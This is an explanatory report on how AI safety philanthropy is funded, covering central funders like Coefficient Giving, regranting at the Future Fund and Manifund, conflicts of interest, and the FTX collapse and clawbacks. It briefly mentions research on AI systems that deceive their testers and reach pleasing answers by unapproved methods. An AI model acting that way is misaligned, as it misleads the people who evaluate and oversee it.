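# Regranting, donor lotteries and impact certificates: decentralized funding of AI safety

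## How AI safety grants are usually made, and what can be decentralized

AI safety is the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. AI companies employ some of its researchers, and philanthropy supports many of the others, along with training programs, policy groups and people working alone. Most of this philanthropic money passes through a few central foundations and funds, whose staff or committees read proposals and decide which to fund.

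Since 2015, some donors have tried to decentralize parts of grantmaking. In regranting, a donor gives individuals budgets to grant to others. Fast grant rounds shorten the application and promise an answer within days or weeks. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a weighted draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Impact certificates are tradable claims to the credit for a project's good effects. A philanthropist can buy them once the work is done.

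### The main funders

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

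Other funders are much smaller than Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes a yearly round in which a panel of "recommenders" advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his giving. The 2025 panel had twelve members, and SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the expected total at $34.92 million, about a tenth of Coefficient's figure. SFF estimates $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give around $100 million in 2026, though not all of it to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer to the field in 2026.

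Much more funding may be coming. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). This modelled projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI both selling shares to the public. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Anthropic has since done so. He also suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI companies, in which case a crash in AI shares would shrink the fortunes of old and new donors at the same time.

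### From application to payment

A small research group that wants $300,000 to study how AI systems deceive their testers might answer an open call. A current example, on another subject, is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which has about $10 million to give. The application should take under an hour, with a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. A funder might also approach the group first. Coefficient identifies most of its grantees itself, and the process starts when one of its investigators contacts them.

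Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the process into five stages. The investigator first talks with the group and writes a short note, and senior staff decide whether to go further. A full investigation then typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what exactly the group would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the group would do with more or less money. Large or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

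Much of the review is about the applicant. Reviewers ask how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking*. Relying on references favours people who have already worked with someone the funder knows over capable strangers.

Coefficient's investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two. Smaller funds often vote. At the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, one manager investigates the application and scores it from -5 to +5, and the other managers may then add their own scores. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the average score needed for approval is likely between 2.5 and 3.

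Legal checks come next. Coefficient generally recommends grants to a partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, instead of paying them directly. The partner does its own due diligence and can in principle refuse, but over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leaders conditionally approved have been paid.

A research group without charitable status may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money and passes it on. Sponsors are common enough that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a "receiving charity" beside each organization. A lone researcher can get sponsorship by applying to Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in July 2026. Under the rules in its *Apply for funding*, staff check whether the work counts as charitable and, if so, provide the sponsorship.

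In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment at Coefficient was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits other than universities, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities abroad. An ordinary grant to an American nonprofit took about two to four months from the start of the investigation to payment. Afterwards the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and renewing the grant requires another investigation.

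Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It once took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, holds a Fields Medal, so an unknown applicant should not expect the same pace.

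### What applicants and donors complain about

The Survival and Flourishing Fund draws the sharpest complaints about delay. It holds its main round once a year, and in 2026 applicants had to apply by 22 April for recommendations due in September. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the fund's software and now runs Lightcone Commons, told Chen that the application was "extremely difficult and confusing". Chen, who had just applied, called it the most complicated he had ever seen.

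To shorten the wait, the fund lets selected people make "speculation grants" before the round is over. For a small group with two months of salaries in the bank, a late grant can have the same effect as a rejection. But in 2026, Habryka said, the fund blocked speculation grants to advocacy organizations, and about 25 groups that had been expecting money did not get it on time. He estimated the sum at between $3 million and $10 million.

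Some delay comes from funders waiting for one another to pay, which grantmakers call donor chicken. Suppose two funders both think a project deserves $100,000, and either would pay the whole sum if the other were not there. Each would still prefer the other to pay, because it could then spend its own money on the next project on its list. So both wait, and the project stays unfunded in the meantime.

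Each funder is reasonably thinking about counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the second funder would have paid a month later anyway, the first funder's $100,000 gets the project funded a month sooner and lets the second funder use its own money for something else. The first funder cannot tell whether this is a good use of its money without knowing the second funder's plans.

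One answer is a rule for splitting a project's cost. Habryka (2026) illustrates it in *Lightcone Commons* with two funders, one willing to give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. Some temptation to wait remains. As Habryka told Chen, an evaluator can still rank a good project low, expecting others to pay for it, and the funders have to watch for that.

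Small and unusual projects have a different problem. Assessing them takes nearly as much work as assessing large ones, so an investigator who can spend a month on either a $30,000 grant or a $3 million grant will usually choose the large one. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Its recent growth has leaned towards large grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

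Part-time evaluators are also short of time. A recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the panel had more than 200 applications to review and each member was nominally expected to work 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. The recommender worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more in past rounds, and still felt short of time. The fund expects every member to look at every application, which Habryka and Chen both think makes no sense.

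Averaging scores can also count against unusual ideas. Imagine three managers at a fund with a pass mark of 2.5. One loves a proposal and gives it +5, while the other two see no merit in it and give it 0. The average is about 1.7, so the proposal fails. A safe proposal that all three score at +3 passes.

Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how value is distributed across grants. Hits-based giving is the policy of accepting many failed grants because a few large successes should provide most of the value. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected with Stanford, who wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If returns are distributed like that, rejecting a small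 project that would have become a large success loses a lot of value. But a central funder found MATS and backed it early, so professional staff can evidently make small, unusual bets. Coefficient Giving also chose the example itself, and nobody can tell from one success how many similar grants failed.

The last complaint is that funding depends on a few people's judgment. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants as their main work, and many of them know one another. Open Philanthropy once expected at least 90% of a program officer's grantmaking to be something that two of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10% could be "discretionary", with only basic checks. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* criticizes cautious, bureaucratic grantmaking organizations for making correlated mistakes. When evaluators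 share a blind spot, they all reject a project that falls into it, so applying to more funders doesn't help.

A donor with a new fortune also has to find someone to trust with it. Habryka thinks hiring a stranger for this makes so little sense that many donors turn to relatives or old friends, who may be poor judges of research.

These critics' claims call for some caution because Habryka and Chen both run alternatives to the older funders, and Lightcone Commons charges a fee of up to 5% on top of each grant. The recommender who wrote about the 2026 round is also an evaluator for the new platform. Still, Coefficient acknowledges the staff shortage, and the nine-minute figure follows from the fund's own rules and the number of applicants.

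### Four things that can move

An ordinary grant bundles together several jobs that need not stay in one office, and "decentralized" can refer to any of them.

Finding projects and deciding which ones to fund can be decentralized separately. A funder that opens a call for proposals hands part of the search to applicants, while its staff keep the decision. Even at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, certain senior staff have small pools of money for discretionary grants that skip the standard approval.

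The timing of funding can also change. A grantmaker who decides before a project starts estimates its ex ante value, which is what it can be expected to achieve given all the ways it might go. Its ex post value, which is what it did achieve, is easier to see, but someone who pays afterwards still has to guess what would have happened without the project.

When a project fails, the donor usually bears the loss, while the grantmaker who chose badly loses some reputation and perhaps a future budget. Who bears the loss also depends on when the donor pays. If a philanthropist pays only for finished work, whoever covers the researchers' salaries in the meantime risks never being paid.

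| Arrangement | Who finds projects | Who decides | When they judge | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central funder | Its staff, or applicants through open calls | Staff or a committee | Before the work | The funder's donors |
| Regranting | Mostly the individual budget-holders | Each budget-holder, subject to light checks | Before the work | The donor who supplied the budgets |
| Fast round | Mostly applicants | A few evaluators and funders, or one evaluator in urgent cases | Before the work, on a short deadline | The round's funders |
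| Donor lottery | The winner of the draw | The winner | Before the work | Everyone who paid into the pool |
| Impact certificates | Investors, and founders looking for investors | Investors first, then the final buyer | Investors before the work, the buyer after it | Investors, or founders who paid their own way |

Real programs mix these rows. On *Lightcone Commons*, a donor can give someone a budget for immediate grants, much as in regranting. If that person grants a project $10,000 and the project is also awarded money in the next round, the $10,000 goes back into the person's budget. The person finds the project and decides alone, but other people's later judgment affects how much the person can spend next time.

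The last column covers only money. If a project causes harm, for instance by publishing a method that makes AI systems easier to misuse, most of that harm falls on people who put no money into any of these arrangements.

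## Regranting: how it works and the argument for it

A regranting program gives budgets to individuals, who decide which grants to make. The program's operators check each grant on a few fixed grounds, such as legality and the risk of harm, and then pay the recipient. A grant that passes normally goes ahead even if the operators would have chosen a different one.

The Future Fund, part of the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pioneered this model in 2022. It funded work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) described regrantors as independent part-timers who would come up with their own ideas, handle all contact with recipients and take responsibility for the quality of their work. Manifund launched a smaller program in 2023 and has run one every year since.

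A foundation's program officer also finds projects and argues for them, but is an employee and usually needs approval from superiors. The Future Fund's regrantors were not employees and could not speak for the fund. The closest thing to regranting inside a foundation is the discretionary money that some senior staff at Coefficient Giving control.

The Future Fund also used advisers, who recommend projects but leave the decision to someone else. Alongside more than 100 regrantors, it had over 50 "grant recommenders", who had a short form for their recommendations and were given some deference but no budget (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Unlike a recommender, a regrantor who meets a promising researcher can offer money, subject to the checks.

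Some funders also use "regranting" to mean giving money to another grantmaking organization. Beckstead and colleagues called their $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy an experiment with regranting, and Devex's *Open Philanthropy aims to award $150M in new Regranting Challenge* describes a contest for programs at other foundations. Neither is regranting in the sense used here, because the money goes to an institution with its own staff and procedures.

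Manifund also broadened the term in 2026, when it invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as "self-funded" regrantors. Because the donor and the regrantor are then the same person, nobody delegates anything. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, the benefits are fiscal sponsorship, grant agreements, payments and the company of other regrantors.

### Choices in designing a program

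| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per person | $100,000 to a few million dollars, expiring after about six months | $50,000 to $400,000 in 2023, $100,000 or more in 2025 |
| What staff check | Possible harm, conflicts of interest, effects on the community, charity and tax rules | Legitimacy, legality, public benefit, fit with the charity's mission |
| Pay for regrantors | Yes, for the volume and quality of their grants | None at the 2023 launch |
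| Further money | Top-ups from the fund's staff | Top-ups from Manifund or from donors who like a regrantor's choices |
| Regrantors' names | Not published | Published, with their reasons for each grant |

A small budget limits how much a bad regrantor can waste, but it also limits the ideas people bring to a good one. Joel Becker, who had about $50,000 in Manifund's first round, writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he had hoped people would tell him about someone talented who should start a new organization. Nobody did, and he suspects this was because a new organization would have cost more than he had.

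The checks are light in both programs, though the Future Fund's went further. Its staff turned down some proposals that looked harmful, and Beckstead and colleagues admit they may also have stopped good ones whose risks they could not judge. Manifund's checks are mostly legal. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, which governs Manifund's grants, requires recipients to promise not to spend the money on political campaigns or improper private benefit. Staff then read the proposal for charitable eligibility and briefly search for the recipient online, which might reveal fraud but not a bad research plan.

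Regrantors' pay is harder to get right. The Future Fund based part of it on whether the fund later supported the projects a regrantor had started. This rewards regrantors for starting projects that last, but also for guessing what the fund's staff will like, even though the fund had recruited them to find what its staff would miss. Manifund suspected that this scheme created bad incentives and began with volunteers. Ozzie Gooen, who had sat on a grantmaking committee, pointed out in reply that some people could only do the work if they were paid.

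### The argument and its weak points

The basic argument for regranting is that regrantors can find projects a central funder would miss. In 2022 a Future Fund regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it instead of a pending offer from a law firm. Beckstead and colleagues thought that most of their regrants went to projects they would not otherwise have known about. They also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. If both estimates are right, the regrantors helped more by finding projects than by deciding which ones to fund.

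Manifund has sometimes overstated the contrast between its regrantors and other funders. In 2025 it described its regrantors as proactive and named Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) among the funders that wait for applications. But Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, as Manifund acknowledges in its own overview of funders.

Which projects a regranting program finds also depends on who its regrantors are. When Manifund announced its first 14 regrantors, a reader complained that they probably all moved in similar circles, and Manifund conceded that the group was extremely centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what they funded. Manifund's list of people it would like as regrantors for 2026 includes many staff from AI companies and well-known safety organizations, and Manifund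 also hopes to invite grantmakers from Coefficient and Longview. The list's category for "people with interesting networks" has one name, a student on leave to work at an AI safety center.

Becker had expected his unusually large network to be his advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He did prompt three of the eight recipients to ask for money, which a fund that waits for applications would not have done.

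Manifund also argues that the first $100,000 many part-timers grant will do more good than the last $100,000 a professional grants. Suppose a professional has ranked 50 projects costing $100,000 each, whose value falls in even steps from 10 units of good to 1. A part-timer knows of only three, worth 4, 2 and 0.5. The part-timer's list is much worse on average, but moving $100,000 from the bottom of the professional's list to the top of the part-timer's gains 3 units. Moving a second $100,000 gains a little under 1, and moving a third loses almost 1.

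So the argument favors many small budgets, and it is in some tension with giving more money to regrantors whose first grants went well. A good first grant may show good judgment, or it may have gone to the one excellent project that the regrantor knew about. Becker expects returns to fall faster for a single regrantor than for a central fund, because early grants use up the regrantor's few good leads.

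The example also assumes that a part-time regrantor can tell a 4 from a 0.5. Manifund would like its regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants, which leaves no room for an investigation like Coefficient's. Five hours may be plenty for a $10,000 grant to a former student, whose work the regrantor has already seen, but it is very little for a $200,000 grant to a stranger. Having so little time to check grants therefore pushes regrantors towards people they already know.

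Deciding alone should also allow riskier grants. An enthusiastic regrantor can fund a project that a committee would reject for its low average score. But a regrantor can also mistakenly fund a harmful project that any colleague would have stopped, a danger known as the unilateralist's curse. Gooen, who had seen both systems, thought he did his best grantmaking in a team.

Regrantors influence each other's decisions. After Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, publicly backed the group that became the research organization Timaeus, two other regrantors added money partly because of his endorsement. Regrantors can also hold back while waiting for each other to pay. Chen recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and another organization, Apollo Research, in which everyone thought the project was good but nobody was sure whose budget should cover it.

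Speed is easier to demonstrate. The Future Fund usually approved grants within 72 hours, and Manifund can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. But Coefficient's two to four months include the investigation, while Manifund's figure counts only the time after the regrantor has decided. A busy regrantor can leave a proposal unread for weeks. A few weeks after handing out its first budgets, Manifund said grantmaking was slower than it had expected.

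Manifund argues that a regranting program can grow more easily than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage people before it can trust them with money. A regranting program can start someone on a small budget and raise it if the grants look good. Beckstead and colleagues reported that regranting took less than half as much of their team's time per dollar as their open call for applications. That figure leaves out the regrantors' own hours, and at five hours a month each, it takes about 32 regrantors to match one full-time investigator. Many regrantors may make no grants. More than half of the Future Fund's had made none by June 2022, though the program was then less than halfway through its six-month trial.

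Manifund adds that regranting trains grantmakers, and it cites Becker, who went on to METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. But METR hired him for technical work, so the move is weak evidence of training in grantmaking. Becker's own account is better evidence. He says he had given to charity for years without much scrutiny of how he chose, and that having to defend his choices in front of professional peers made him examine it.

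Training grantmakers means giving beginners money to grant. In 2023 Manifund gave $50,000 budgets to Chen and to his wife, who was building its website. An anonymous reader objected that she had no record as a grantmaker and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. She agreed that it looked bad and that no ordinary funder would hire her for the role, but said making real grants had shown her what to fix on the site. Another reader thought she would have learned almost as much with $10,000.

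Manifund had told its main donor beforehand, and one commenter argued that only the donor was in a position to object. That is formally right, since the donor can always stop paying. But Manifund recruits donors who care about AI safety and have little time to learn the field. They delegate because they cannot easily judge the grants, so they would also struggle to notice when a regrantor chooses poorly.

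### Secret or public regrantors

The Future Fund published many of its grants but kept its list of regrantors private. In June 2022, Beckstead and colleagues posted an update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A reader called quinn then asked for a list of regrantors sorted by subject.

Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list of regrantors would bring them too many requests. He also thought it would defeat the purpose of regranting, which was to let people act on what they already knew, not to have a hundred new grantmakers process applications. Ryan Carey worried that a list would make the system easy to game, because someone with a harmful project could approach one regrantor after another until one said yes.

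Gavin Leech was more concerned about what publicity would do to the regrantors. An applicant could read a regrantor's entire blog to write the proposal that person would find hardest to refuse. Any new acquaintance might be after money, and Leech knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of the flattery. Linch Zhang, then at another fund, was unsure this was worse than what already happens to anyone who can offer jobs or prestige. Leech thought it probably was, because a grantmaker's explicit job is to listen to applicants.

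Leech also acknowledged that secrecy makes nepotism harder to spot and rewards people who spend their time socializing in the right places in the hope of meeting someone with a budget. The Future Fund's open call had given outsiders another way to seek funding, but the fund had just said it did not plan to repeat the call soon. He suggested that regrantors post anonymous notes on what they were looking for, each with a form attached.

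Manifund chose to make its regrantors' identities public a year later, and Becker's experience suggests that the fears about flattery were exaggerated, at least for small budgets. Only a few people treated him differently, and he felt able to handle it. Leech wrote in 2022 that he would probably decline to be a public grantmaker, but he became one at Manifund in 2025.

Publicity has helped some recipients raise more money, because other funders can read a regrantor's reasons. It also excludes some projects, and Manifund told people with sensitive proposals to apply elsewhere. An early grant for medical expenses led readers to ask how much of a recipient's life should be searchable online. Jesse Richardson of Manifund discusses a harder case in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a regrantor's $200,000 grant to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI systems. For confidentiality reasons,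 the public proposal gave almost no details of the test. Richardson worried that such tests can help companies build more capable AI, but had too little information to tell whether this one would.

### Funding a colleague

Suppose a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit has a $100,000 regranting budget, and a colleague wants $40,000 to spend six months on an idea that their employer won't pay for. The regrantor has worked beside this colleague for two years and thinks the idea is excellent. Probably nobody else knows the colleague's ability as well. But the two are friends, they may publish together, and saying no would make the office unpleasant.

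A central funder can reassign an evaluation when the investigator has a conflict of interest. Under Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, investigators keep a list of close friends, mentors, past employers and financial interests. Lawyers review the list and can require the investigator to disclose the conflict to the other approvers, hand the evaluation to an independent reviewer or withdraw. Outsiders rarely learn which of these steps was taken, because the organization stopped publishing such relationships by default in 2017, citing the privacy of staff and grantees.

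Committees disagree about whether a member with a conflict of interest should withdraw. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) presented a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a committee of part-time grantmakers. Members would disclose close friendships and substantial collaborations but still vote. He argued that only one or two members usually understood a given project, and that the grant tended not to happen when they stepped aside. Will Bradshaw found this too lax. Jonas Vollmer replied that a member who gives up their vote can still tell the others what they know. EA Funds' *Conflict of interest policy*, a working version covering that fund and its sister funds, is close to Vollmer's view. Members withdraw by default but may still give information, with exceptions when nobody else can judge the application.

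A regrantor who decides alone has no committee to take over, so if they withdraw from a decision about a colleague, the colleague gets nothing unless another regrantor steps in. The Future Fund let regrantors fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, but it kept the right to refuse a grant. An individual donor had urged it not to ban such grants, because several of his most promising grants had come through personal connections.

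Two of Manifund's grants help show where the line might be drawn. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who led the group that became Timaeus, before he funded the group. Richardson calls this the ideal use of regranting because donors benefited from Hubinger's knowledge of a little-known researcher. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication that his center was starting and that he now edits. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but considered the grant a poor use of the regranting program. Donors who admire the center can give to it directly, and those who want Hendrycks to discover other people's work got nothing from this grant. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, saying that the publication was only weeks old and that an earlier, similar grant of his had had time to show results.

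The colleague's $40,000 falls between these two. If it went to the shared employer, the regrantor couldn't even propose it under the rules that Habryka's draft supplemented. If it goes to the colleague personally, the regrantor's inside knowledge is worth using, but someone else should have a say. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, arranged this when a researcher asked for money to assess the impact of AI safety organizations. He listed his positions in the field, paid only part of the cost so that other donors would have to judge the project too, and asked for the results to be put in a public database. The regrantor could likewise offer the colleague $20,000, disclose the relationship publicly and leave the other half to people who don't share the office. If none of them will contribute after reading the case for the grant, the regrantor has good reason to wonder how much of their own enthusiasm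 comes from friendship.

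## The FTX Future Fund's regranting program, 2022

When it launched in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if it found enough good projects. Most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and three of his colleagues also made large contributions. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led a team of four. They treated the year as a test of ways to give away large sums, and regranting was one of the first they tried. If the decentralized methods failed, they expected to rely more on choosing projects themselves.

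### Setting up the trial

Regranting began in late February with a pilot group of about 20 people. In its call for more regrantors, the FTX Future Fund (2022) asked for people with good grant ideas that its own staff would probably miss. Anyone could apply or nominate someone else. The fund leaned towards people who had no easy access to money and who might learn from the experience, and it warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. It also discouraged grants to organizations that other effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

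In early April the program grew to more than 100 regrantors. The fund had advertised budgets of at least $250,000 but lowered the minimum to $100,000. Many more regrantors had budgets near the bottom of the range than near the top. The fund set aside over $100 million for the trial, which was due to end around the start of October. An even split would have given each regrantor roughly $1 million, so much of the money was presumably in a few large budgets or held back for top-ups.

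Paying regrantors partly by volume and letting unspent budgets expire encouraged them to spend, and the quick review gave them no reason to wait. Yet by mid-June more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money. If about 50 regrantors were active, they had made an average of three to four grants each. Beckstead and colleagues weren't surprised by this unevenness, but they didn't explain it.

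They had also decided partly at random who would get a budget and who would only recommend grants. This helped them avoid quarrels over who had been chosen, and it could have shown whether having a budget helps people find better projects. That is usually hard to tell, because funders normally give budgets to the people they trust most, who may already be better judges. Drawing lots among similar people removes that difficulty. The fund could have waited a few years, rated the projects each group brought in, and attributed any clear difference to the budgets.

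Parker Whitfill, a reader of the fund's June update, suggested two more tests. The fund could approve or reject some proposals at random, or compare projects that scored just above its funding cutoff with those just below it. Both tests would have required someone to check years later what had happened to the rejected applicants as well as the successful ones.

### Where the money went

By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, less than a third of the money set aside.

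| Size of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million | About $18,000 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7 million | About $150,000 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million | About $2.1 million |

About two-thirds of the grants were under $50,000, and a typical regrant paid for a few months of one person's time. But the 11 largest grants made up about three-quarters of the money, and a foundation would normally spend months investigating grants of that size. The argument that regrantors know things a central funder doesn't is much more convincing for the small grants, because a regrantor may well be the only grantmaker who has seen a particular student's work, while an organization that can use $5 million has usually met other funders.

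Beckstead and colleagues described five of the 11 largest grants. Those five totaled $9.5 million, and the six they did not describe averaged more than $2 million each. The regrantors' names were secret, so outsiders also couldn't tell who had chosen any of the 11.

AI received 60 regrants worth $11 million, more than any other subject. These made up most of the fund's 76 AI grants and a little over half of its AI spending. Another 41 regrants, worth $7 million, went to effective altruism. Regrants outside these two areas included $150,000 for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed the American Covid vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, and $32,000 towards a master's degree in architecture for a student who wanted to build shelters for surviving catastrophes.

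### The AI grants and what became of them

The largest AI regrant the fund described was $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. This grant was nearly half of what regrantors gave to AI. Ought wanted people to supervise AI systems by checking each step of their work instead of only the final answer, which leaves a system less room to reach a pleasing answer by a method nobody would approve of. Elicit became a separate company in 2023, and researchers use it to find and summarize papers, but any effect on AI safety is much harder to establish.

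The research group AI Impacts got up to $250,000 to repeat a much-cited 2016 survey of machine learning researchers on when AI would outperform people. It ran the new survey that summer, and 738 researchers replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. People who argue about AI risk have quoted that figure since, so the grant had some influence on public debate.

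ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week course held in summer 2022, received up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students about machine learning and its safety problems. That is about $4,900 per student if every place was filled. Several other regrants paid for contests. The largest offered $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers gave third prizes to 11 tasks and decided that no entry deserved a first or second prize.

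Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research, mostly in AI safety. Across the whole program, more than 30 grants of $1,450 to $175,000 helped people train or change careers. Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. In 2025 he was the lead author of a METR study that measured the length of software tasks AI can complete. This length became one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Apart Research started with the help of a $95,000 regrant and still runs research contests and training in AI safety. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel got $76,000 for staff, equipment and travel, and has since interviewed the heads of several leading AI companies.

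These examples show that regrantors backed some capable people early, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people whose summer of research led nowhere rarely write about it and the Future Fund did not publish every grant. Some of the successes might have happened without regranting. In July 2022, Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund was inviting people who wanted to train in AI safety to apply to his fund, which he thought was better equipped to assess them than many individual regrantors were. Kwa or someone like him could have applied there, though perhaps with a longer wait.

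### The collapse

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. They also had fundamental questions about whether the business that financed the fund was legitimate. They gave recipients an email address and offered to answer questions on their own time.

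FTX had publicly promised its foundation at least 1% of its revenue from fees. The FTX Examiner (2024), a court-appointed lawyer who reviewed the investigations into the company, found that the foundation's money had come instead from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' deposits with the company's own funds. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

Some recipients had made plans that depended on grants they never received. A doctoral student at Cambridge had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, a summary of reporting by Reuters. Recipients who had already been paid worried about having to return the money, and some felt uneasy about keeping it when FTX's customers had lost their savings. ABI (2023), a bankruptcy institute, noted that some researchers were trying to repay their grants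 before anyone ordered them to.

### Demands for repayment

When a company goes bankrupt, the people who take over its assets on behalf of its creditors (the "estate") can try to recover money it paid out beforehand. Early reports on the Future Fund mentioned a rule about payments made in the last 90 days before a bankruptcy, which would not have covered most of the spring's regrants. But the estate later relied mainly on fraudulent transfer law, which also covers older payments. It applies to payments a company made to cheat its creditors, and to payments it made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. A charitable donation can easily fit the second description, even if the recipient suspected nothing.

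FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and contacted more than 300 nonprofits, which had together received over $200 million. They started with the largest donations and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. The FTX Examiner found that by spring 2024 the lawyers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

The cutoff for "smallest" mattered a great deal to people with regrants, but they did not know what it was. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, says that many recipients of less than $50,000 had also received letters demanding repayment. Someone who had spent $20,000 on a summer of research could therefore get a letter from a law firm and not know whether the firm would follow up.

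Those who settled got very different terms. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation. It had passed some of the money on, and a commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* noticed that the settlement papers described suing many of these smaller recipients as uneconomical. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had received $1.5 million from FTX through another nonprofit and distributed it to charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the other nonprofit each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024, which protected the charities that had received the money.

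At least one organization chosen to handle a regrant, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), returned all its FTX money. It was supposed to administer $155,000 for a contest on training AI systems in the game Minecraft with human feedback.

In early 2024 the estate told the court it hoped to repay customers and other creditors in full. One bankruptcy lawyer thought the claims against recipients might then, in theory, go away, but they didn't. In November 2024, as a two-year deadline approached, the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days, many of them unrelated to charity. White's *Not just one bad apple* lists among the defendants several nonprofits the Future Fund had supported, including the pandemic prevention group SecureBio ($1.2 million), Nonlinear (about $570,000) and Goodly Labs (about $680,000), as well as the prediction market Manifold ($508,000). SecureBio's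 grant had come through the fund's open call, so the estate was not singling out regrants. The estate had also sued Beckstead and others in a separate case over life-science investments, and it later settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried.

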